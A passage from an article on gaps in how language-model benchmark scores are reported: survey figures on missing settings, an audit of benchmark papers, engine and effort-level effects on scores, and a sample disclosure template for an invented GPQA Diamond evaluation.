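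| | June 2026 paper | Later website figures |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of model, benchmark and metric | 50,461 | 134,652 |
| At least one required setting missing | 96.5% | 78% |
| Token limit or output length missing | 95.6% | 77% |
| Temperature or other sampling settings missing | 93.9% | 76% |

Much of the improvement could come from a few well-documented additions rather than from evaluators becoming more open. The collection has more than doubled, and a single source can contribute hundreds of benchmarks. The website also describes the missing items differently, so the two sets of figures may not use the same definitions.

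Both sets of figures could overstate or understate the problem. They depend on what the project's software collected, so a token limit that appears only in a paper's appendix may count as missing. But a record can meet the June paper's minimum without giving the prompt, effort setting or extractor, all of which can change a score.

For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outside evaluators had reported, the developers' records contained none of the required settings, while the outside evaluators' records contained an average of 16.6% of them.

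Readers also rarely have a second organization's score to compare. In the survey, 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs had a result from only one organization. Of the 181 groups with results from more than one organization, 52% contained results that differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold. That threshold doesn't account for sampling noise, so on a small test like AIME, many of these differences could be due to chance.

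Benchmark papers leave out important details too. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after finding two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for what was supposedly the same model. An afternoon of reading didn't settle which to trust. They then checked 12 well-known benchmark papers for five kinds of information:

- the benchmark version, questions and grader
- the software and tools around the model
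- the model and its sampling settings
- the cost
- the reasons for failures

Each paper received 0, 0.5 or 1 on each item. Four older benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU, averaged 0.66, while eight agent benchmarks averaged 0.38. None of the agent papers gave the cost of running the models, and only two of the 12 papers fully described the sampling settings. This was a small pilot in which one person scored each paper once, and some of the scores are debatable. For example, the SWE-bench paper received a zero for its agent software, although it had tested models without agent software. Treating that item as not applicable would have raised the paper's average.

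Papers also often omit the name of the inference engine, the software that runs the model. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues of 9,018 papers that ran language models on local computers. Among those that released no code, only about 36% named the engine. Pape and colleagues also ran one reasoning model on GSM8K with five engines, keeping the other settings the same, and its scores varied by 16.6 points. Some of that difference came from default settings that a user could correct.

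Some developers' reports do include details that these surveys don't count. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss model card covers effort levels, tools and response length. Google DeepMind says that it ran repeated trials and that it tested Gemma 4 without tools.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra is less informative because it reports the model's best result at any effort level. Choosing the highest of several scores biases the result upward somewhat. If five effort levels were equally good and OpenAI ran each once, the best GPQA Diamond score would exceed the true average by up to about 1.6 points. The bias would be much smaller if OpenAI averaged several runs at each level.

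Independent testers have shown that fuller disclosure is practical. Artificial Analysis and Vals AI both publish their prompts and extraction patterns.

### A short report for one result

The template below covers the choices most likely to change how a reader interprets a score on a question-answering benchmark. Its entries describe an invented evaluation of an open-weight model, here called Example-32B.

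| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Result** | 78.0% pass@1 on GPQA Diamond |
| **Purpose** | Comparison with other models, each using its own chat template |
| **Model and access** | Example-32B, release 1.2, in BF16 on the evaluator's own computers; engine name and version in the run file; tested November 10, 2026 |
| **Questions and attempts** | All 198 questions, 16 independent attempts at each (3,168 responses) |
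| **Prompt** | Question and options, then "End with a line such as 'Answer: C'"; no system message or worked examples; options shuffled for every attempt |
| **Effort and sampling** | High effort; temperature 0.6 and top_p 0.95, as the developer recommends |
| **Tools** | None |
| **Tuning** | Token limit chosen on 40 GPQA questions outside the Diamond subset; no tuning on the test questions |
| **Token limit** | 64,000, including reasoning |
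| **Tokens used** | Mean 12,500; median 9,800; 95th percentile 38,000 |
| **Truncation rate** | 1.5% (48 responses) |
| **Unfinished runs** | Counted as wrong; the score would be 78.5% with forced completion and 79.2% if the evaluator dropped them |
| **Refusals and technical failures** | No refusals; 11 failed requests, all successful when repeated |
| **Extractor** | Last letter after "Answer:", then last letter in a box; code published |
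| **Extraction rate** | 98.2% (3,111 responses); 9 finished responses had no readable answer |
| **Grader** | Exact match with the correct letter |
| **Scoring check** | Extractor agreed with a human reader on all 100 responses in a random sample; a second extractor gave 78.2% |
| **Uncertainty** | 95% interval of 73.7% to 82.3% for similar questions; plus or minus 1.0 point for repeated tests on these questions |
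| **Stored outputs** | All responses, with token counts and reasons for stopping; hash published; text available to auditors on request |

Neither uncertainty figure covers a change of procedure, such as a different effort level.

Readers can use the response counts to check whether missing answers could explain a difference from another model's score. Of the 3,168 responses, 2,471 were correct and 57 had no extracted answer. Even if all 57 had been correct, the score would have risen only to 79.8%. Missing answers couldn't explain why another model scored 85%, although a different effort setting or prompt still might.
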